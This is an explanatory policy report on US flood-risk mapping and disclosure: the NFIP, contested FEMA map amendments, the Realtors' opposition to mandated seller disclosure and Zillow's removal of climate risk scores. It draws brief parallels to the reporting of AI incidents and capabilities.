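# Commercial resistance to flood-risk disclosure and what it implies for AI incident and capability reporting

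## How flood risk is mapped and how buyers learn of it

Flood-risk disclosure is the practice of telling people who buy, rent or lend against a property how likely it is to flood. In the United States it relies on an official federal map of flood-prone land and a mix of federal and state rules about who must tell a buyer what. Property owners, developers, estate agents and insurers have tried to influence both the map and the rules, sometimes to withhold information and sometimes to add it. People who write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) have a related problem, because the company that builds an AI model usually knows more than anyone else about what it can do and what has gone wrong with it, and publishing either can cost the company money. How far half a century of flood disclosure can guide AI rules depends on how the flood system works, starting with the insurance programme behind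 the maps.

### The bargain of 1968 and the mortgage rule of 1973

Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) in 1968, when private insurers mostly found it unprofitable to cover floods on terms that people could accept. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs it. Towns and counties can choose whether to join, but they must regulate building on their flood-prone land if they want federal flood insurance for their residents. A participating community must require permits for development in the mapped flood zone and make builders raise the lowest floor of new homes to at least the height that a reference flood would reach, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2025). FEMA writes these standards, but they bind builders only once the state or locality has enacted them, and local officials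 enforce them. Reviews that FEMA commissioned estimated that 58% to 70% of buildings fully comply.

Few owners bought flood insurance in the NFIP's early years, and some communities stayed out of the programme because they feared that limits on building would cut their tax revenue. So in 1973 Congress tied insurance to borrowing. The U.S. Code's *42 USC 4012a* bars federal agencies from approving finance for buying or building in a mapped flood zone where NFIP insurance is available, unless a flood policy covers the building. Federally regulated banks must set the same condition on their mortgages, and so must Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. A companion provision, the U.S. Code's *42 USC 4106*, pressed communities to join. From July 1975 it barred federal agencies from financing flood-zone property in any community outside the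 programme.

Participation rose greatly after that. More than 22,000 communities now belong, and the NFIP had 4.55 million policies in May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026). But FEMA estimates that only about 4% of homeowners have flood insurance. Congress keeps the programme going through short extensions. It passed 35 between late 2017 and August 2026, and then another that runs to December 11, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *National Flood Insurance Program Extended Through Dec. 11* (2026).

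The mortgage rule does not cover buyers who pay cash or borrow from family members. Lenders, not FEMA, enforce it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Brief Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program* (2024). Even where the rule applies, compliance has been uneven. A 2006 study estimated that it ranged from 43% in the Midwest to 88% in the West.

Still, the rule seems to do more than the map does by itself. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2017 study of New York City in which 73% of mortgaged properties in the flood zone carried insurance by 2016. Among properties in the zone without a mortgage the figure was 37%, about the same as outside the zone. If living inside the line were enough to make people insure, the unmortgaged owners should have stood out, and they didn't. (This is one city, a few years after Hurricane Sandy, and people who own a house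 outright differ from borrowers in other ways.)

### How FEMA makes a map

The official map of flood risk is FEMA's flood insurance rate map. To make one, engineers study an area's rivers and coast and use records of past floods to estimate how high the water would stand in a flood that has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. They then compare that height with the elevation of the ground. The land that such a flood would cover becomes the Special Flood Hazard Area, or 100-year flood zone. Past floods are a poor guide to future ones where the climate is changing or where new paving sends more rain into the same stream.

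FEMA then issues a preliminary map and meets local officials. Federal regulations require a 90-day appeal period, as FEMA's *BFE Status* explains. FEMA announces the appeal period in the Federal Register, in two printings of a local newspaper and by letter to the community, according to its *Appeals and Comments*. After dealing with the objections, FEMA sends the community a Letter of Final Determination. The community must then write the map into its own law within six months, after which the map takes effect, according to FEMA's *Community Members' Guide to Initiating Map Revisions*. Owners and communities can still request amendments and revisions afterwards.

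The mapping process is slow. The Congressional Research Service says that a new or revised map is designed to take three to five years, but that six and a half years or longer is common. FEMA's own advisory council thinks 25 months would be ideal. In one revision described in FEMA's slides, *FIRM MAP Appeal Process*, work began in 2019, the preliminary map came out in April 2024, and FEMA projected that the final map would take effect in spring 2026. There is no fixed timetable for starting a revision, and some rural communities still use maps from the 1980s.

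Residents can also be unaware of flood-map changes published in the Federal Register. In Syracuse, New York, where remapping ran from 2006 to 2016, some people first heard of the result when their bank wrote to tell them to buy insurance.

### What one line hides

The map has several zones, but the boundary of the Special Flood Hazard Area matters most legally. Inside this area, federal building standards apply and borrowers must buy flood insurance, which is optional elsewhere. Lenders apply the insurance requirement based on the location of the building, not the plot. Under the joint answers of five regulators, reproduced in the Farm Credit Administration's *Examination guidance FAQs*, a house with one corner in the zone needs insurance, but a house doesn't if only its garden reaches into the zone.

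The zone also used to help set the price of a policy. Since October 2021, FEMA has priced new policies on the features of each property instead, so the price varies with the degree of risk. The zone boundary still determines who has to buy a policy under the mortgage rule, so that requirement depends on a yes-or-no classification of risk.

The name "100-year flood" makes the risk sound remoter than it is. It suggests one flood a century, when what it describes is a 1% chance every year, and those chances add up over the life of a loan. If a house has a yearly chance *p* of flooding, the chance that it gets through one year dry is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it gets through *n* years dry is (1 − *p*)^*n*. So the chance of at least one flood is

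1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A house at the edge of the 100-year flood zone has a 1% chance of flooding each year, so its chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives the same figure in *As Flood Risks Increase, Most Americans Still Don't Have Insurance for It*. At the edge of the 500-year zone, where the yearly chance is 0.2%, the 30-year chance is 1 − 0.998^30, or about 6%. These calculations assume that the yearly chance stays fixed and that a flood in one year doesn't affect the chance of one in the next. Where flooding is getting worse, the true figures are higher.

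The same formula shows what the boundary conceals:

| Yearly chance of flooding | Chance of at least one flood in 30 years | Side of the line | Must a borrower with a federally backed mortgage insure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 71% | Inside | Yes |
| 1% | 26% | Inside | Yes |
| 0.9% | 24% | Outside | No |
| 0.2% | 6% | Outside | No |

A homeowner with a 1% annual chance of flooding gets a warning and a legal duty to insure. A neighbour at 0.9% runs nearly the same risk but gets neither, and may reasonably conclude that the house is safe. An owner at 4% is more likely than not to see a flood before paying off the mortgage, yet has the same label as the owner at 1%. Better engineering would not fix this, because any single threshold has the same effect.

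FEMA's maps also generally do not account for flooding from heavy rainfall. GAO's *Flood Insurance*, a report of October 2026, used data from the private risk modeller First Street and counted about 13 million high-risk properties outside the mapped zone. The exact number depends on First Street's model, but storm damage also suggests that the zone misses many at-risk homes. When Hurricane Harvey hit Houston in 2017, nearly three quarters of the damaged homes were outside the 100-year zone. GAO estimates that 43% of properties inside the zone have flood insurance, against 2% outside. Some of that gap is reasonable because risk is on average lower outside the zone, but it is not lower for the 13 million high-risk properties.

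### How a buyer finds out

Anyone can look up an address on FEMA's map website, but few buyers seem to learn of the flood risk in time. *Adapting to Natural Disasters through Better Information* (Lee, 2025) cites a 2002 paper by Chivers and Flores in which only 14% of buyers in high-risk areas had learned of the risk before closing, the day the money and title change hands. This is a single old finding, so it is weak evidence of the national rate.

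Under the traditional rule of *caveat emptor*, Latin for "let the buyer beware", a person selling a house had no general duty to disclose defects. The buyer had to inspect the house and ask questions, and unless the seller had been deceitful, the buyer bore the loss from any defect found later. But buyers may now learn of flood risk through a notice from the lender or a form from the seller.

Congress added the lender's notice in 1974. The U.S. Code requires a lender to warn the borrower in writing if the building is in a Special Flood Hazard Area, describe the duty to insure, and state that both the NFIP and private companies sell policies. The lender determines the flood zone using a standard federal form, or pays someone else to do so and guarantee the result. Under the regulators' joint answers, lenders must check the zone and send the notice even when the NFIP cannot sell policies because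 the community is outside the programme or the programme's authority has lapsed.

The weak point of the notice is its timing. The statute requires it "a reasonable period in advance" of the day when the buyer signs the contract or the other papers of the sale. In practice, regulators count back from closing. Their final guidance treats ten calendar days before closing as reasonable, according to CUNA, a trade association of credit unions. By then a buyer has normally signed a contract, put down a deposit and paid for an inspection. The notice comes early enough to arrange a policy, but late for deciding whether to buy the house or what to offer for it. Cash buyers, and borrowers whose houses stand just outside the mapped flood zone, get no such notice.

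In states that require seller disclosure, the seller fills in a standard form about the property's condition, covering anything from cracked walls to flooding. The form can reach cash buyers as well as borrowers. Estate agents did much to spread it, for their own reasons. Lee counts 26 states in the contiguous US that adopted a form with a flood question between 1992 and 2003. Five others adopted a form without one. Sellers typically hand the form over before closing, but state rules differ. A form can change the offer if it arrives before the contract, but one that arrives just before closing comes too late, as the lender's notice does.

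The form is also limited to what the seller knows. Most such rules follow an actual-knowledge standard, which requires sellers to disclose what they know but not to find out more. A seller who has never looked at the flood map can therefore honestly answer that they don't know.

The forms also differ in what they ask. By Lee's count, as of 2021, five of the 26 states asked only whether the property was in the mapped zone. The other 21 asked about past flood damage, and most of those also asked about the zone. An answer about the zone repeats any error in the map, as the lender's notice does. Asking about past damage can identify a house that the map misses, but only if the house has already flooded and the seller knows it.

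### The AI terms, and four readings of the flood record

AI rules similarly distinguish between what has happened and what could happen. An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A *capability disclosure* is a developer's statement to the public or a government about what its model can do, including anything dangerous. It is more like a flood map than a seller's account of past flooding, because it concerns harm that may never have occurred. Some of this reporting is now compulsory, for example in California.

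The history of flood-risk disclosure can be read in four ways, which would lead to quite different AI rules. The most familiar reading is that hazards stay hidden unless the law requires disclosure, because owners and developers lose money when a map or form reveals the risk and will work to keep it from being revealed. Critics of mandates reply that forced disclosure spreads bad information. For example, a buyer whose seller truthfully reports that a house is outside the flood zone on a 1980s map may be worse informed than a buyer who is told nothing.

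Another reading is that industry accepts disclosure, and may even campaign for it, when the rule shifts liability for a bad sale to someone else. On this reading, the most important feature of a proposed rule is who pays when a statement is false or missing. The most pessimistic view is that disclosure alone changes little, because people who have read the warning buy the house anyway and insure it only if a lender requires it. The New York insurance figures are consistent with that view but don't establish it, because they cover people who already owned their homes, and a warning might have its effect earlier, while a buyer is still choosing between houses.

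## The case that hazards stay off the map unless disclosure is compelled

The most familiar reading of the flood record is that people have more reason to shrink a mapped flood zone than to expand it. Those inside the zone face building rules and an insurance requirement that a neighbour across the street may escape, so they have a reason to get the boundary moved. Almost nobody outside the zone will pay an engineer to bring the boundary closer. If nothing counters this pressure, the official map will come to understate the hazard, even if each person who contests it is behaving reasonably.

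Property owners can save enough by getting out of the flood zone to make a request worthwhile. *Flood Risk Mapping and the Distributional Impacts of Climate Information* (Weill, 2023) put the average federal policy at $1,012 a year inside the zone and $419 outside it. A surveyor or engineer costs a homeowner hundreds of dollars, sometimes thousands. An owner who spends $1,000 on a successful request and then drops a $1,012 policy recovers the money within a year. The zone no longer sets the price of new policies, so the saving now comes mainly from dropping cover rather than paying less for it. Developers have more at stake because being in the zone can determine whether a project goes ahead at all.

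In California, the boundary of a mapped hazard zone also determines what sellers must tell buyers. Most states require sellers to disclose only what they know. But Lefcoe (2004) explains in *Property Condition Disclosure Forms* that California's Natural Hazard Disclosure Law makes sellers check the hazard maps and disclose the zone whether or not they knew of it. If a house is removed from such a map, its seller no longer has to disclose the zone.

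Industry resistance goes back to the first years of the NFIP, when real-estate and construction firms pressed communities not to join. Those firms stood to lose buildable land, so this is better evidence of resistance to regulation than to information. Once Congress tied mortgages to NFIP membership in 1973, the argument shifted from whether to have a map to where to draw its lines.

Congress has since changed what owners pay for insurance inside the mapped flood zone. The Biggert-Waters Flood Insurance Reform Act of 2012 raised many premiums towards the real cost of the risk, and the Homeowner Flood Insurance Affordability Act of 2014 partly reversed it. Owners can object to a premium without disputing the flood risk, so the reversal was not necessarily a win for people who want hazards hidden. If anything, cheaper insurance weakens the motive to fight the map.

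A smaller provision of the two laws, which bears more directly on the map lines, requires FEMA to tell members of Congress when a map update will affect their constituents. Legislators therefore hear early about maps that will cost voters money. FEMA's *Notice to Congress* (2025) is part of a monthly series that began in June 2014. Congress also created an expert council in 2012 to advise FEMA on its maps, but Undark (2025) reported that the council no longer existed by August 2025.

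### How a town, an owner or a builder moves the line

A town can appeal a flood map while it is still preliminary. The formal right of appeal covered estimated flood heights until December 2011, when FEMA extended it to the boundaries of the flood zone. An appeal must include technical data, such as an alternative model of how the water flows. The City of Key West's *Appealing New Flood Maps* warns residents that "My home has never flooded" is not enough.

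The town therefore needs an engineering firm, and small towns may not be able to get one in time. In Montana DNRC's *Missoula County CCO minutes* (2025), a county commissioner asks whether an appeal has ever succeeded and is told that one did in Gallatin County, but that it took a lot of data and close work with FEMA's contractors. Mequon, a Wisconsin city of about 25,000 people, believes its new map overstates the risk because the map leaves out readings from a federal water gauge. The city had no flood modellers on staff and hired a firm only after the appeal period had ended, according to The Assembly.

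A single owner can ask for a map amendment at any time, usually because the building stands on a natural rise that the map doesn't show. FEMA's *How to Request a Letter of Map Amendment (LOMA)* (2022) acknowledges that the scale of its source maps can put small patches of high ground in the flood zone by mistake. A surveyor measures the lowest ground touching the building, and FEMA compares it with the height of the 1% flood. FEMA's training course teaches that to remove a whole plot from the zone, the surveyor has to measure the plot's lowest point to a tenth of a foot. Some of FEMA's letters only confirm that a house was outside the zone all along, according to its *Mapping 102 workshop slide deck* (2024).

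Builders can also bring in soil, called fill, to raise the land above the flood height, and then ask FEMA to revise the map. Tempus reported in *Presto chango* that FEMA considered 3,128 requests involving developers' fill between October 2019 and September 2020 and approved about 90% of them. Nebraska's floodplain chief said developers there raise a site by a foot and then get it taken out of the flood zone.

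The engineering case for this reading is strongest for developments built on fill. A survey can correctly show that a new house stands above the flood level, while the water that used to spread over the site flows onto neighbouring properties. Frank Thomas, a former senior FEMA official, recommended in 2000 that the agency stop revising maps for developments on fill, because the surrounding communities take on the extra risk without knowing it and without compensation. FEMA still grants these revisions. The National Association of Home Builders has no blanket policy on map changes. Its environmental policy head told Tempus that if a local government considers an area suitable for housing, insurance and protective measures let people live where they choose.

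Larger map revisions can be based on a new flood model instead of added soil. In Houston, the developer MetroNational wanted to sell a golf course in the 100-year flood zone when rules restricted the use of fill for housing. It hired engineers to redo the area's flood model, and in July 2015 FEMA removed the land from the zone over residents' objections. A residents' group later alleged that the model included a nonexistent channel that carried water uphill. FEMA reviewed the case again and said it found nothing false or fraudulent. Joe Rossi, a flood specialist at an insurance firm, told Tempus that he didn't think he had ever seen a developer request a revision that would enlarge the zone.

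Delaying a new flood map can be worth money to a town even if it expects to lose its appeal. During the appeal, the old map stays in force, or there is no map, and builders can put up houses on land that the new map would restrict. Larry Larson, of the Association of State Floodplain Managers, has heard of local leaders who appeal for this reason, though this evidence is only anecdotal. Delay does not always suit developers. Sioux Falls, South Dakota, spent about $65 million on its levees and expected a new map to cut the number of properties in the flood zone from 2,400 to about 500. Route Fifty's *Scrambling for High Ground in FEMA Flood Map Disputes* reports that some developers there put off projects until the map arrived. They wanted FEMA to move faster because they expected the new map to favor them.

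### What people fight about

Sarah Pralle, a political scientist at Syracuse University, studied these negotiations in research from 2018. She interviewed FEMA staff, state floodplain officials and city employees, read local newspapers and planning documents, and attended public meetings in Syracuse after the city's long remapping dispute. These methods are good for learning what people argue about, but they are poor evidence of how often people get their way. The arguments were mainly about the cost of insurance. Elected officials tended to treat a smaller flood zone as a success, while city engineers and planners cared more about whether the model was right, and some of them lost the argument within their own cities.

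New York City's appeal against its flood maps shows how hard it is to separate financial motives from technical ones, because the city had a large financial motive and also a technical case good enough to persuade FEMA. FEMA's preliminary maps put 71,500 of the city's buildings in the 100-year flood zone. The city's consultants put the number at 45,000, and in June 2015 the city asked FEMA to remove the other 26,500 or so. Daniel Zarrilli, who ran the mayor's resilience office, said openly that the city was worried about affordability. But he also agreed that the floodplain was growing, though by less than FEMA thought, and the appeal rested on specific objections to how FEMA had modelled storms and tides. In October 2016 FEMA agreed to redraw the maps.

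In New Orleans, officials lobbied FEMA for seven years after seeing an unfavorable early version of the new flood map. The preliminary map of 2014 lowered the flood-risk rating for areas where 52.9% of residents lived and left it unchanged for another 44.4%. City officials credited new levees and better drainage, and Weill also notes that the Army Corps of Engineers had spent heavily on levees, floodgates and pumps. Whether these works make a house below sea level low-risk depends on how much one trusts the levees.

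By contrast, parts of Algiers Point, a neighbourhood that had stayed dry in Hurricane Katrina, now fell inside the zone. About 70 owners appealed, led by a developer with six rental properties there, and the city then filed its own appeal. They argued, among other things, that FEMA had mistaken a row of trees in satellite imagery for a ridge. A city official told Route Fifty that FEMA had unofficially admitted the mistake. So the people with most to gain from a smaller zone had found a real error, which FEMA might never have noticed without them.

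Livingston, a Montana town of about 8,000 on the Yellowstone River, better supports the suspicious reading. The Army Corps found hundreds of homes at high risk. The mapmakers ignored the town's 1930s levee because nobody had certified it. Both of Montana's senators wrote to FEMA on the town's behalf. High Country News' *Rising rivers don't necessarily follow the lines on a map* reports that Livingston then paid for a $270,000 remapping effort, which shrank the mapped floodplain by 95%. FEMA adopted the new map in 2011.

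The new map also moved farmland that the town had annexed for growth from the 100-year flood zone to the much less regulated 500-year zone. A hospital went up there despite some local opposition. When the river rose in June 2022, the building stayed dry, but water cut it off and officials evacuated every patient. The flood also made a woman's home in the 500-year zone unlivable, and she had no flood insurance. Livingston's planning director says the smaller 100-year zone has been good for the economy and brought investment that would not otherwise have come.

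It is harder to say which map was right. A 500-year zone is expected to flood occasionally, so one flood there does not prove that it should have been a 100-year zone. It is odd to ignore an existing levee when estimating where water will go, but also odd to rely on one that no engineer has certified. In the flood study now under way, FEMA still requires the levee to be certified before the map can show a lower risk behind it, according to the City of Livingston's *Livingston Risk MAP update* (2025).

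The best-known case is Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp on the Guadalupe River in Texas. FEMA put it in the Special Flood Hazard Area in 2011. After an appeal, the agency removed 15 of the camp's buildings from that area in 2013, and it removed 15 more at a sister site in 2019 and 2020, while the camp was expanding (Foley, Keller and Mustian, 2025, *FEMA removed dozens of Camp Mystic buildings from 100-year flood map*, Associated Press). On July 4, 2025, a flash flood killed at least 27 campers and counsellors and the camp's longtime owner, Dick Eastland. The flood hit hardest at the older site, whose buildings FEMA had removed from the hazard area in 2013.

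Pralle reviewed the amendments and noted that some of the exempted buildings were within two feet of the flood level, even by the camp's own figures. Pralle also found it disturbing that a camp in charge of so many children would get exemptions. In the Maxwell School's *Pralle Featured in Associated Press, NY Times Articles* (2025), Pralle also said that flood maps should be expanding broadly, not shrinking.

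Yet the case is weaker evidence against the appeals than it seems. Experts told Foley and colleagues that the flood was far more severe than the 1% (100-year) flood on FEMA's map. Chris Steubing, who heads the Texas association of floodplain managers, said that buildings two or three feet higher might still have been lost. A building can stand above the 100-year flood level, as the rules require, and still be deadly in a worse flood. The removals did lift the insurance requirement and loosen the building rules for 30 buildings in a valley known for flash floods. Nobody outside the camp knows why it appealed, but experts suggested that it may have wanted to avoid insurance, pay less for it or build more cheaply.

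### Where the 1.4 million comes from

Reporters choose to write about cases like these. To find a broader pattern, Lea and Pralle (2021), in *To Appeal and Amend*, laid building outlines over recently updated flood maps and counted the buildings that moved in or out of the flood zone between the preliminary and current versions. A net total of more than 20,000 buildings moved out. Changes were more frequent where homes were more expensive, buildings were newer and a larger share of residents were white.

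We would expect this if money buys map changes, but also if maps contain errors everywhere and only wealthier owners can afford to correct them. Newer buildings may also stand higher because builders have had to meet the flood rules. Lea and Pralle's conclusion is about fairness and holds under either explanation.

The flood scientist Beth Tellman cites a much larger number, a net 1.4 million properties removed from flood zones between 2006 and 2019, in the Nelson Institute's *The New Gerrymander*, an essay about owners and developers who contest the maps. The number includes every change FEMA made in its map updates, not only those that somebody requested. It comes from Weill, who compared the old paper maps, which FEMA had scanned in the late 1990s, with the digital maps in force in 2019. In the places that both sets cover, about 2.4 million homes left the zone and about 1 million entered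 it, which reduced the total from 6.3 million to 4.9 million.

Weill then checked the changes against First Street's flood model. Of the 2.4 million homes that left the zone, the model agreed with FEMA on 1.7 million. Of the roughly 1.1 million that entered it, the model agreed on only about half. So FEMA's removals look more accurate than its additions, which one would not expect if lobbying were behind most of the removals. Weill concludes that local politics is unlikely to explain most of the rezoning. Better modelling explains much of it, because a finer map can exclude a small rise that an older map would have included in the zone. Between the two sets of maps, the zone's outline grew 37% longer while its area rose by only about 6%.

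That still leaves some 700,000 homes that FEMA removed and First Street's model would have kept. Lobbying could account for some of them, but part of the disagreement is only about whether to count flooding from heavy rain, as First Street's model does. Removals were also more common in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents, even among homes with similar modelled risk. This is roughly the reverse of what Lea and Pralle found, most likely because they studied changes made after a preliminary map comes out, when owners and towns have the most influence, while Weill mostly counted changes from the redrawing itself.

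The largest mapping error in Weill's comparison was the omission of more than 5.2 million homes that First Street's model places in the 100-year zone but both the old and new maps left outside it. Rain accounts for most of this discrepancy. As of 2020, FEMA had also mapped only about a third of the country's 3.5 million miles of streams. Black Lake in Michigan, which is ringed with holiday cabins, straddles two counties. One has a flood map from 2012, and most of the other has never had one, according to Fortune's *FEMA told these families they weren't in a flood zone* (2026).

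Money is a large part of the reason. In 2013 the Association of State Floodplain Managers estimated that finishing the flood maps would cost $4.5 billion to $7.5 billion. FEMA also gives priority to places that are already developed, so a developer who buys a field at the edge of town may find no mapped flood zone there to contest. Hazards do stay off the map on a very large scale, but often without anyone resisting.

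The omissions matter because people consider the mapped flood zone when deciding whether to keep insurance. Weill estimates that one household dropped its flood insurance for every five homes that a map update moved out of the zone. Nationwide, the updates reduced the number of policies in force by about 100,000.

### What a 90% approval rate can mean

FEMA grants most of what owners ask for. A figure from the agency, which was in the press by 2014, was about 30,000 amendment requests a year with 89% of them successful. Pralle told the Associated Press that FEMA approves about 90%. The rate for developers' fill was about 90% as well, and Nelson Institute gives almost 90% for all kinds of map letter, with more than 420,000 exemptions granted since 1985. (These figures overlap and probably all trace back to FEMA's own records, so they confirm one another less than they seem to.)

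A high approval rate doesn't show that FEMA approves applications without scrutiny, because owners find out most of the answer before they apply. Suppose 100 owners think their houses are wrongly in the flood zone and each hires a surveyor. The surveyors find that 60 of the houses are too low, and those owners give up. The other 40 apply, and FEMA approves 36. The approval rate is 90%, although only 36 of the original 100 owners got what they wanted, and FEMA may have been strict with every applicant. An agency that approved applications with little scrutiny could also have a 90% approval rate.

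The motive for an appeal doesn't show whether it has merit either. Chad Berginnis, who heads the Association of State Floodplain Managers, told Route Fifty that 95% of appeals are ultimately about not having to buy insurance. He also thought that towns contest only a small share of the maps and that FEMA's work is mostly pretty good. People who want to save money will still tend to apply when they have a good case, because a bad one wastes the surveyor's fee.

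But flood-map corrections can work as a one-way ratchet even if FEMA is careful and every owner is honest. Suppose a map wrongly includes 100 houses and wrongly omits another 100, so its total is right. Then 80 of the wrongly included owners apply for removal, and FEMA correctly grants every request. The map now has fewer errors, but it wrongly includes 20 houses and still omits 100, so it understates the number at risk by 80. The owners of the omitted houses have no reason to report the mistake. This seems to me the best version of the case, and it would apply wherever the party burdened by a label also chooses which errors to correct, as when AI developers set the danger thresholds for their own models.

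Better evidence would come from checking how often the removed buildings later flooded. If 10,000 of them still faced a 1% chance of flooding each year, about 100 would flood in an average year. If FEMA was right to remove them, the number should be lower. Floods come in clusters, so a fair test needs data from many places and years, and a comparison with buildings at similar heights whose owners never applied. According to the Nelson Institute, Tellman's team has begun a similar study, matching FEMA's map changes with satellite images of past floods and checking whether levees and fill pushed water onto neighbours. The work will take two years, and satellite images can miss small, local floods.

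Independent engineers could also remeasure the ground at a random sample of buildings, including those that FEMA refused to remove and those whose owners never asked. If only the maps were wrong, the new measurements should match the ones that owners filed. If owners or their engineers overstated the heights, an unusually large share of the filed heights should be just above the flood level, with the independent measurements below it. This check would not work for sites raised with fill unless the engineers also modelled the surrounding land, because builders have good reason to raise a site only just high enough, and any harm would be to neighbouring properties.

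## The property industry's case against mandated hazard disclosure

Estate agents and sellers who oppose stricter hazard disclosure object that hazard figures are too rough to apply to a single house, that owners can't contest them, that the law already requires sellers to disclose floods, and that the cost falls on people who did nothing wrong. The strength of these objections depends on whether a rule would require disclosure of a fact about the house, such as a flood in 2015, or a model's estimate, such as a 12% chance of flooding next year.

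### FEMA's proposal to Congress

FEMA asked Congress to make flood disclosure a condition of the NFIP, as building rules already are. Under its draft text, the programme would stop selling new policies wherever no state or local body required sellers and landlords to disclose flood risk. States would have two years to comply, or up to five if they explained what they still had to do. Most mortgages in the flood zone depend on a flood policy, so few states could realistically refuse.

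Sellers would have to disclose in writing what they know about past flood damage and flood insurance claims, any notice that the building has flooded repeatedly, and any federal duty to keep the property insured. They would also have to pass on FEMA's data about the property's risk and the rough cost of insurance, as far as feasible. The buyer would get all this before signing a contract, whereas the lender's notice usually comes after. Landlords would have to disclose less, and only for leases of 60 days or more.

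FEMA argued that many buyers and renters don't know their flood risk when they sign, and that consistent minimum standards would reduce the property industry's legal exposure.

The National Association of Realtors (NAR), the estate agents' trade association, disagreed. It commissioned the Legal Research Center to survey the law in all 50 states and Washington, D.C. The survey found that every one already requires disclosure of known material facts about a property, including past flood damage. According to the survey, FEMA had looked only at the questions on compulsory forms and had ignored statutes and court rulings. RISMedia's *NAR Reveals Survey of Flood Disclosure Policies* (2023) reports the association's other objections, which were that the new form would tell buyers little, that sellers would struggle to complete it, and that small mistakes would invite frivolous lawsuits. NAR (2025)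 repeated its objection to a "one-size-fits-all" federal form when it updated the survey.

FEMA's draft contains no such form, though. It sets out the minimum a disclosure must contain and leaves states or local bodies to require disclosure through their own laws, which can ask for more. FEMA would still decide whether each version was good enough and how sellers present the risk data, so the worry about federal control has some basis. But a state whose form already covered the minimum could probably keep using that form.

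### Whether sellers already have to tell

The survey seems to conflict with a count by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, which found that 23 states do not require sellers to disclose whether a home has flooded. *Dean, Garbarino Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill for Transparency in Property Flood History*, from the office of Rep. Madeleine Dean, cites that figure. The two counts probably differ because NAR includes general duties to disclose known problems, while the environmental group looks for a specific duty to disclose past floods.

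Whether a state asks specifically about flooding can matter to a buyer. Suppose a cellar flooded eight years ago and the owner replaced the boiler and the plaster. If a form asks whether the house has ever flooded, the honest answer is yes. If the law only requires the owner to disclose material defects, the owner may decide that none remain. A court might disagree, but the buyer would first have to find out about the flood and sue. In states that already ask about flooding, a second form would indeed mostly duplicate the first.

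Pew Charitable Trusts' *Home Sellers Should Disclose Flood History and Risk to Buyers* (2017) describes a resident of Harker Heights, Texas, who did not know of the home's flood history and whose house flooded 20 times in 13 years. The resident may not have known because the law had a gap, because the seller broke the law, or because the seller didn't know either.

Pennsylvania's governor signed a law on flood disclosure by home sellers in late October 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Pennsylvania Law Addresses Flood Risk Disclosure by Home Sellers* (2026). The state's legislators evidently thought the existing duties were incomplete, but the law also supports NAR's argument that states can handle flood disclosure themselves.

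NAR has also argued that extra questions don't work. At a conference in June 2019, its insurance specialist, Austin Perez, pointed out that the states with the most disclosure requirements have the most flood losses. NAR presented this as evidence against a federal mandate, but the evidence is weak because Louisiana has more reason than Nevada to ask sellers about floods and would have larger losses under any disclosure rules. A fairer test would compare each state's losses before and after it changed its rules.

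### The Realtors' alternative

NAR doesn't oppose disclosure as such, and in 1991 it began campaigning for seller disclosure forms. It also backs the Flood History Information Act, which would require FEMA to give buyers the number and dollar value of the flood insurance claims on a property. Federal privacy law stops FEMA from giving that history to a prospective buyer, who has to get it through the owner. At the 2019 conference, an agent from Chicago compared the idea to Carfax, a service that lets buyers check a used car's history.

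The bill would solve a problem that FEMA's own proposal leaves in place. Under an actual-knowledge standard, a seller who bought the house three years ago may honestly report knowing nothing about a claim from 2005, but FEMA's records do not depend on the seller's memory or honesty.

But a claim exists only if somebody had flood insurance, and most homeowners don't. When an uninsured house floods, the owner may be the only person who knows, unless FEMA paid disaster aid. Buyers would also have to ask for the records. The two proposals would therefore work better together, and Congress could pass both. NAR supports the one that gives the work to FEMA but opposes the one that gives it to sellers, which could expose them to lawsuits.

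Neither the bill nor FEMA's proposal is law. Representatives Madeleine Dean and Andrew Garbarino introduced the bill in two earlier Congresses and reintroduced it on February 4, 2026 as U.S. Congress' *Flood History Information Act of 2026* (2026). The House sent it to the Financial Services Committee that day, the last action listed in BillTrack50's *US HR7355* (2026). NAR wants Congress to include the bill in a long-term renewal of the NFIP, but in September NAR's *National Flood Insurance Program* (2026) reported that the responsible committees had not introduced such a renewal. FEMA's proposal therefore also has no obvious bill that could include it. NAR still wants disclosure requirements to stay with the states.

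### Zillow's risk scores

The biggest recent fight over accuracy was about risk scores that no law required anyone to publish. On September 26, 2024, Zillow, the largest US property listing site, began showing climate risks on homes for sale (Botros, 2024, *Home listings now come with their climate risks*). First Street supplied the scores for flood, wildfire, wind, heat and air quality. Zillow said at the time that more than 80% of buyers considered such risks.

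The California Regional Multiple Listing Service (CRMLS), which runs a database that estate agents use to share listings, objected to the flood figures. Its chief executive, Art Carter, told Inman that whole neighbourhoods had a predicted 50% chance of flooding this year and a 99% chance within five years, although they had not flooded in the past 40 or 50 years. He added that most of those predictions had not changed in almost five years.

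In November 2025 Zillow removed climate risk scores from more than a million listings, according to The Real Deal's *Zillow drops climate risk scores after industry pushback*. Jones argued in *When climate-risk data disappears* (2025) that Zillow complied quickly because it depends on the CRMLS feed. Zillow said only that it was following the varying requirements of listing services, and it made the change nationwide. CRMLS said it had not changed its rules, according to Real Estate News' *Why did Zillow remove climate data from its home listings?* (2025).

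Accounts of the motive differ too. The New York Times reported that agents had complained that the scores hurt sales. Carter said that CRMLS had received no complaints from agents or brokers and had no objection to First Street's flood scores, which run from 1 to 10. CRMLS did object to the predicted probabilities and the flood map layers, according to *Zillow Quietly Removes Climate Risk Scores From Listings* (Garza, 2025), so Zillow took down more than CRMLS says it wanted removed.

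Buyers can still find the information if they look for it. Zillow kept a link from each listing to First Street's free score for the house, a climate layer on its search map, and FEMA's flood zone on the listing. But First Street's founder, Matthew Eby, told The Guardian that many buyers would be "flying blind". He said the risk would remain, and families would discover it after the purchase instead of before. He blamed a difficult housing market for the pressure to remove the scores, defended the models as peer-reviewed and tested against real events, and asked critics for evidence.

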